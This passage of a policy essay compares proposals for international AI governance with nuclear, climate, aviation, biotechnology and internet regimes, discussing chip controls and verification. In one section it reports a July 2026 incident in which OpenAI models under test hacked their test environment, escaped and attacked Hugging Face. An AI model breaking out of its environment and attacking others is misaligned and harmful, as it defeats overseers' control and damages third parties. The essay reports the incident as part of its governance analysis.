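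Defenders of the nuclear model can concede all this about weights and propose counting chips instead. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the best point at which to govern AI, partly because its supply chain is concentrated. Big training runs are also detectable, because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips, and officials can count them and estimate how much computation they can do.

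| | Fissile material | Advanced chips | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does theft leave a gap?** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **What limits supply?** | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | A handful of manufacturers | Almost nothing |
| **What can an inspector measure?** | Mass and enrichment | Number, location and, with the right tools, use | Only the copies someone discloses |
| **Does it reveal its purpose?** | Partly, through the level of enrichment | No | No |

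Sastry and colleagues concede that a fixed compute threshold misses more systems each year, because chips improve and developers learn to get the same performance from less computation. They also acknowledge that some dangerous systems, such as narrow models trained on biological data, may need little compute. Badly designed controls could invade privacy, damage the economy and concentrate power, and many of the proposed tools need more research before anyone could rely on them.

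In their 2025 AI Frontiers essay, Horowitz and Kahn reject the substitution. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only when its members control something that others cannot get without them. They argue that AI has no such input. They agree that the chip supply is concentrated, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch firm, ASML. But they expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually, and they cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia's chips into China as evidence that chips get through even tight controls.

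Smuggling is weaker evidence against export controls than critics suggest. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, yet few people conclude that nuclear export controls were useless. Controls that are sometimes evaded can still make a programme slower and more expensive. The difficulty of smuggling also depends on how many chips are needed. Training a frontier model takes thousands, which are hard to smuggle and hide, while running Kimi K3 takes eight.

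Their argument from efficiency has held up better. Kimi K3 uses only 16 of its 896 specialised sub-networks, called experts, for each token (a word or piece of a word), which greatly reduces the computation. vLLM then raised its speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second on the same 16 chips by having a small model draft text for the large one to check. Bomb designers also learned to use less material, but a chain reaction needs a minimum mass, and nobody has found an equivalent minimum for AI.

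These savings apply to running a model, though, and the newest evidence on training shows an increase in computation instead. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", meaning computation used to improve the model after its initial training. Better methods helped, but the company also needed more chip time, so a government that can ration chips can still slow that kind of progress.

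Horowitz and Kahn also argued in June 2025 that if open models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states have less reason to amass restricted chips, and a regime that monitors only frontier models will miss much of what matters. The past year has strengthened this argument, as the best open model is now about three months behind the frontier and open models are already good enough for many uses.

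Chips still limit how much anyone can do with a downloaded model. *Export Controls and Intangible Goods*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that cloud computing is physically limited because graphics processors can do only so much work at once. A criminal group with 32 rented chips may be able to run Kimi K3, but it cannot run ten thousand copies. This limit offers some protection against harms that depend on scale, such as mass surveillance, but less against those where one good answer might be enough, such as advice on making a pathogen.

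Chips therefore most resemble uranium when the aim is to slow down whoever is training the next frontier model. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can keep competitors from catching up for a while, but a treaty meant to last for decades, as the NPT has, would need an input that stays scarce.

### What an inspector could check

An agreement to limit AI could also fail if nobody could tell who was cheating, even if AI depended on a scarce input. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker examined the NPT and related treaties, arms limits between Washington and Moscow, and bans on nuclear tests. In each category, the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure, and it detected the few known attempts at serious cheating.

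The record includes only known cases, so a perfect deception would not appear in it. Earlier, weaker systems did fail. Early IAEA safeguards concentrated on the facilities that states had declared, and they repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, mainly by making it easier to investigate suspicious sites, often after tips from intelligence agencies.

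Baker applies this only to training on large numbers of specialised chips, with monitoring mechanisms built into the chips themselves. He expects three main obstacles, and thinks preparation could bring each of them down to a level that nuclear negotiators managed:

- **Secrecy.** Companies and governments will fear that inspectors might expose their data and software. States did accept something comparable, and the superpowers even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But AI inspectors would need secure methods of checking chips without reading what is on them.
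- **Cost.** By Baker's rough calculation, inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards do, or less. The chip mechanisms would have to be cheap as well.
- **Lack of precedent.** Nuclear inspection grew in stages, beginning with research reactors and spreading to all of a state's nuclear facilities. Baker suggests starting with a limited AI system that governments could expand quickly if they became more worried.

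This is a good answer to the claim that software cannot be inspected, if the treaty covers training. An inspector can count chips and, if the research succeeds, check what they have been doing without examining the software line by line. Inspecting chips does not help with a model that is already public, because a few rented chips running Kimi K3 would fall far below any threshold Baker has in mind.

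Panda and his co-author James McKeon (2026), both nuclear specialists, think AI researchers borrow too loosely from this history. The IAEA checks activity inside a state to make sure that its civilian programme really is civilian. Arms control verification checks whether states are keeping their promises to each other, and its methods range from highly intrusive inspections, as under the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, to sensors that detect test explosions from far away. Anyone who proposes "nuclear-style verification" for AI ought to say which kind they mean. Counting the chips in every commercial data centre is close to the IAEA's job, while checking a promise between Washington and Beijing to stop training above some limit is closer to arms control.

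Panda and McKeon also advise negotiators to avoid planning only for the worst case, and to expect definitions to be tedious and critical. They recommend that governments assemble technical advisers and do the technical work now, even if a deal looks unlikely, and they propose an exchange between verification experts. But they say the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, and they expect the same for AI.

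A more recent AI Frontiers article, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, goes further and argues that, under a deal to slow AI down, the United States and China could simply give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. It is responding to sceptics who say that such a deal would need futuristic technology to make it cheat-proof.

Access of that kind would avoid much of the problem with inspecting software, since auditors could question staff and follow training runs as they happened instead of deducing everything from a finished file. But it would be very intrusive, because the same companies serve banks, hospitals and armed forces. Auditors inside known companies could also miss a secret project elsewhere, as the early IAEA inspectors at declared sites did. Finding one would probably require tracing chips and electricity, so the auditors would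 need the kind of accounting that Sastry and Baker describe. A slowdown would have to cover the companies that publish their weights too, or the rest of the world could catch up with the audited companies within months.

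## The lack of a single clear catastrophe, and the comparisons proposed instead

After the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, everyone negotiating over nuclear weapons knew that one bomb could destroy a city. AI has had no equivalent event. Some critics think this matters at least as much as any technical difference, because fear helped persuade governments to accept nuclear inspectors.

### Hiroshima and the evidence about AI

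*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023), a comment for the think tank Chatham House, described nuclear weapons as a known and quantifiable danger from early on. Deep fear of nuclear war was a main reason for founding the IAEA and negotiating the NPT. Afina and Lewis saw "no hard scientific evidence of an existential and catastrophic risk" from AI. They thought talk of catastrophe was drawing attention away from already documented harms, especially those to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries.

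The non-proliferation specialist Ian Stewart (2023) made a more political argument the same month in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*. He wrote that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. He drew on nuclear history to argue that states act together only once they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible. Digital Watch's summary of the essay, *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, adds his advice to identify specific paths to disaster before designing controls.

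In *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack instead compared AI to nuclear winter, the cold and famine that could follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked out the sun. They expected AI to disrupt global systems in uncertain, cascading ways, and pointed to disinformation, polarisation and synthetic media as effects already under way. They also warned that treating AI as a sudden, all-or-nothing threat could revive the kind of thinking that made the arms race dangerous. If they are right, governments may never get the moment of shared alarm that Stewart thinks they need.

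Nuclear winter also weakens the contrast Afina and Lewis draw. Scientists predicted it from models in the early 1980s, nearly four decades after Hiroshima, and nobody has observed one. Afina and Lewis themselves cite calculations that fewer than 100 weapons could destroy the conditions for human life. Hiroshima proved that a bomb could destroy a city, but the claim that nuclear war threatens humanity has always rested on inference. That inference is stronger than the one about AI, because physicists understand fire, soot and sunlight much better than anyone understands how a very capable AI would behave.

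The evidence about AI has changed considerably since 2023. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software, the models hacked the systems surrounding the test, broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face told the police about the attack before it knew whose models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited, but Booth notes that similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

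A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly examined the case in September. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said in the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that all three had now come together outside a laboratory. The panel's first, more mundane explanation was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not accept that uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

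Afina and Lewis are still right that nobody has demonstrated an existential risk from AI, and AI has not caused deaths on the scale of Hiroshima. But the concerns are no longer mostly hypothetical. Stewart's claim about paths is also partly out of date, since one path now has a documented first stage, though nobody has shown how it would lead to the end of the world. His political claim has held up best, because governments still disagree about how serious the danger is.

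### Warnings before 1945 and treaties long after

People who defend the nuclear comparison reply that the danger of the bomb was not always obvious either. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes in RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to the founders of the nuclear order as AI's future does to policymakers now. Some scientists saw the problem before there was any public evidence. Besides Bohr's appeals to Churchill and Roosevelt, a group of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago wrote the Franck Report in June 1945, a month before the first nuclear test, and warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race. The warning was prescient but did not change the decision to use the bomb. These cases show that experts can recognise a danger before a disaster, though governments may not listen.

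The dates support the defenders more. Governments founded the IAEA 12 years after Hiroshima and opened the NPT for signature 23 years after it. The Baruch Plan, which came within a year of the bombing, failed. So seeing the catastrophe was not enough to produce a treaty, and the NPT also responded to a forecast. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) recalls President Kennedy's prediction that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The negotiators were trying to prevent that spread before it happened, though they already knew what the weapons could do.

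Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, answer Stewart and other critics directly. They accept that the dangers of AI are less clear than those of nuclear technology, but think the difference matters less for designing an institution than critics suppose. They would copy the IAEA's combination of technical skill, independence and legitimacy. In 2003, for example, the IAEA's director told the Security Council that inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, contradicting the United States. An agency could have these qualities whatever it inspected. They also say the world can't wait 12 years for such an agency.

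In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, another Chatham House paper, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (March 2026) largely accept the critics' point about crises and ask what governments should do about it. They argue that binding international rules on frontier AI are close to impossible for now, because the United States sees no reason to bind its own industry by treaty and China cannot accept outsiders inspecting confidential weights. A crisis might make such rules possible. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 led to nuclear safety conventions that the Cold War had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new international rules for banks.

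Such openings close quickly, so Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare before one comes. Diplomats would draft treaties with agreed red lines. AI safety institutes would get formal powers to act in an emergency, and engineers would build the means to shut models down. Officials would set up back channels between rivals, as the superpowers did in the Cold War. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the COVID-19 pandemic as a warning of what happens when countries improvise.

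Their advice is sensible, but it depends on a crisis of the right size. They expect change to follow rare, highly visible shocks. The slow damage that Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack describe might never produce such a shock, and a sudden disaster could be too large to recover from. The July incident was visible but did little immediate harm. Still, it shows the value of preparation, because a scientific panel already existed and could publish an assessment within about two months.

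Wilkinson and colleagues also say that durable regimes rarely come from foresight alone. That may be true of rules that restrain powerful states, but countries have often cooperated just to make a technology work across borders. They founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865, as Röhrlich notes, and in 1944, before Hiroshima, they signed the convention that created the civil aviation body ICAO. The lack of a single clear catastrophe is a bigger obstacle to a ban or an inspectorate than to common standards, which may be why so many critics look for models outside the nuclear field.

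According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the search for one institution to govern AI had faded by March 2024. Hatz found several proposals that combine parts of different bodies. A government could therefore use more than one of the four comparisons below.

### Climate and the UN's scientific panel

Afina and Lewis themselves proposed the climate comparison, calling for an international agency inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research for governments but leaves policy to them. The comparison suits a danger that is spread across the world, partly gradual and disputed. A shared account of the evidence could also help states reach the agreement that Stewart thinks must come first.

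Two bodies now do this kind of work for AI. The older one grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Bengio, who leads it, says the IPCC inspired it. More than 100 experts contributed to its latest report, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Twenty-nine countries nominated representatives to its advisory panel.

The UN panel is newer and has a wider mandate. The General Assembly established it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. It first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July covering seven areas, from the economy to human rights and security. According to the United Nations press release (2026), the central difficulty is that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. The news site Rudaw quotes the report as saying there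 are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions".

The panel presented these findings to governments in Geneva a few days later. It has since published its brief on the July incident and another on what countries need to benefit from AI. The second brief, described in UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, found that safety protections are easier to bypass in some less widely used languages. The next annual report is due in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027.

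The panel started quickly, partly because it can publish without UN approval. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which is slow but makes the conclusions harder for them to disown. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a body must balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy, and loses authority if it fails to.

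The comparison with the IPCC fails because AI is not part of nature. Backovsky and Bryson describe how France and Canada planned the Global Partnership on AI, apparently as an IPCC for AI. According to some of their informants, governments soon realised that, unlike the weather, AI could not be studied separately from how people govern it. The first Trump administration also insisted that the partnership stay out of developing norms and policy. For at least three years, the partnership's steering committee interpreted this so strictly that its experts could not study AI governance.

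In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) similarly complains that the UN panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the models, although he praises a passage that attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. This matters in practice because AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own models, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission.

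The panel also cannot cover military AI or tell governments what to do. Agreement on the science does not guarantee action. Global carbon emissions have risen considerably since the IPCC began work in 1988.

### Aviation and the certification of states

Airlines are mostly commercial businesses, they regularly cross borders, and flying is very safe. Countries agree on safety standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), national authorities apply them to their own airlines, and ICAO audits those authorities. If a country's oversight is poor, other countries may restrict its airlines.

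Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, would do much the same for AI. Their scheme works in stages:

1. States agree on minimum standards for civilian AI.
2. Each state's regulator applies them to the companies in its territory.
3. A new International AI Organization checks whether the state is doing this properly, and certifies the state rather than the companies.
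4. Participating states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

The last stage is the cleverest because it addresses the usual reason international punishment fails, which is that no country wants the burden of imposing it. Each country's domestic law would already contain the penalties, and certification could depend on having such a law, so states would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules. The scheme also partly answers the objection that an IAEA for AI would let foreign inspectors learn companies' secrets, since domestic regulators would deal with the companies.

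The import ban would be hard to apply to a general-purpose technology. A customs officer can see which airline an aircraft belongs to, but cannot tell from a car part whether an engineer designed it with a model from an uncertified country. If software developers, designers and clerks everywhere use such models, nearly every product might fall under the ban. Open weights make the ban even harder to enforce, because a company in a certified country could download a model from an uncertified country.

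Trager and colleagues acknowledge that states must first agree on the standards. AI evaluators still disagree about what their tests measure, whereas aviation has well-established tests for wings and engines. The scheme also needs the main producers to join. Losing access to other countries' markets would put less pressure on the United States than on a small state, because the United States has leading models and a huge market of its own.

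Aviation's practice of learning from accidents may be easier to borrow than its certification. Airlines report near misses, and independent investigators study crashes and publish what they find. This approach depends on each accident being small enough to learn from. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, cites incident reporting and independent scrutiny as practices that AI can adapt, but warns that they may not be enough as AI agents become harder to monitor. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) likewise praises ICAO's standards, audits and investigations, but concludes that AI governance cannot simply replicate existing institutions.

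### Biotechnology, Asilomar and dangerous inputs

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some worried that a modified microbe might escape and cause cancer, though this had never happened. Leading scientists stopped their own experiments and called for a worldwide pause on certain types of experiment. Vermeer says laboratories universally observed the pause. In 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California, including lawyers, journalists, officials and five scientists from the Soviet Union. They agreed that research should resume under specific restrictions, which soon appeared in American guidelines.

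Asilomar suggests that scientists can adopt restraint before a catastrophe. It is also an obvious model for AI, where researchers often understand a new ability before officials do. Vermeer notes that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, has called for moratoria that parallel those in genetics. Its 2023 letter asked laboratories to pause the training of more powerful models for six months, but the leading companies carried on. The biologists at Asilomar were a fairly small community that depended heavily on public grants, so the government could withhold money from anyone who ignored the guidelines, whereas AI companies have investors and compete with one another.

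Self-restraint later failed in biology too. By 2013 scientists had developed CRISPR-Cas9, a much more precise tool for editing genes, and researchers soon called for a moratorium on using it to make changes that children would inherit. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes. He had broken Chinese regulations and later received a three-year prison sentence, but other researchers had known about his work and not stopped him. When scientists called for another moratorium, many of their colleagues opposed it. Vermeer thinks the first pause worked because it was temporary and people agreed on its purpose, whereas gene editing in humans raised ethical disputes that the safety rules could not settle.

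Biotechnology also offers a control that depends less on everyone's good behaviour. Many companies that make DNA to order check requests against the sequences of dangerous pathogens. This screening could stop someone who got the design from an AI model, even if nobody knew which model they had used, so it matters much less that model weights are easy to copy. But it doesn't prevent other harms, such as cyberattacks, and someone could still order from a supplier that doesn't check.

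Klyman and Piliero would borrow another practice from biology. They want companies to assess dangerous models in secure facilities before release and to meet standards like those for research that makes pathogens more dangerous. This suits open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. But biologists know roughly which experiments on a virus are alarming, while an AI developer may learn what a model can do only after training it.

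### The internet and light regulation

In everyday use, the internet resembles AI more closely than the other technologies do. It is software, private companies run most of it, and people use it for nearly everything. In Vermeer's account, the American government paid for the early research and was an important first customer, but left engineers free to design the system. They circulated proposals openly in documents called Requests for Comments. In 1995 the government stopped funding the main academic network, and the infrastructure became privately owned. Bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) still write the technical standards.

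Mozilla and others have called for AI governance based on openness, transparency and broad access. In practice that would mean voluntary standards bodies and little regulation in advance. In their AI Frontiers essay, Horowitz and Kahn prefer sector-specific rules to a nuclear framework, a position compatible with parts of this approach. Vermeer considers the internet model suitable for AI that poses minimal risks.

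The internet's model of private standard-setting suits dangerous AI much less well. Internet standards largely enforce themselves, because a computer that doesn't follow them can't connect. An AI company that skips a safety test can still sell its model, and may sell it sooner. Private control also limits what governments can do later. The IETF once refused an American request to change its protocols to make lawful surveillance easier, saying this would weaken security and privacy. The IETF may have been right, but if a government had handed AI standards to a similar body, that body could also refuse a request to address a serious danger.

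Vermeer also sees the Collingridge dilemma in the internet's history. As David Collingridge described it in 1980, a new technology is easy to change while its effects are still hard to foresee, but by the time people understand the effects, change has become expensive. Taking an internet approach to AI means accepting this risk in return for faster innovation.

Heavy-handed control of software can also do lasting damage. American restrictions on encryption led engineers to build deliberately weak versions for export, and Vermeer links these to security flaws that people were still finding in 2023. The restrictions also cost American firms sales and left many engineers distrustful of the government. Vermeer advises caution about repeating this approach with AI.

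Klyman and Piliero suggest limiting conduct instead. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, though neither country could stop the other from having the tools to do it. Klyman and Piliero would like a similar pledge on using AI in influence operations. They also suggest adapting the American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea so that countries notify each other before large training runs. Such rules don't require counting copies of software, but someone still has to work out who broke them.

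### The five comparisons side by side

Vermeer would consider nuclear-style governance for AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and tied to physical equipment that governments can monitor, and the genetic engineering model for AI that is dangerous but widely accessible. These categories are hard to apply because an AI system can move between them, as Kimi K3 did when Moonshot published its weights.

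The table compares AI with the other technologies on five features, using greenhouse gas emissions to represent climate. The internet matches AI most closely, but its institutions give governments the least power to stop a catastrophe.

| | General use | Cheap copying | Company control | Ease of verification | Demonstrated catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | Yes | Yes, once the weights are out | Mostly | Possible for large chip clusters, very hard for released models | No |
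| **Nuclear** | Limited | No | Limited, since states built the weapons | Good, if inspectors can enter | Yes, in 1945 |
| **Climate** | Yes, through fossil fuels | No | Shared with state-owned firms | Fairly good, from fuel records and satellites | Serious damage, but gradual |
| **Aviation** | No, one industry | No | Mostly | Good, since aircraft and records are open to inspection | Deadly crashes, but none on a global scale |
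| **Biotechnology** | Several industries | Partly, because organisms reproduce | Shared with universities | Poor, since laboratories are small and numerous | No agreed case from genetic engineering |
| **Internet** | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Easier for cables than for software | No |
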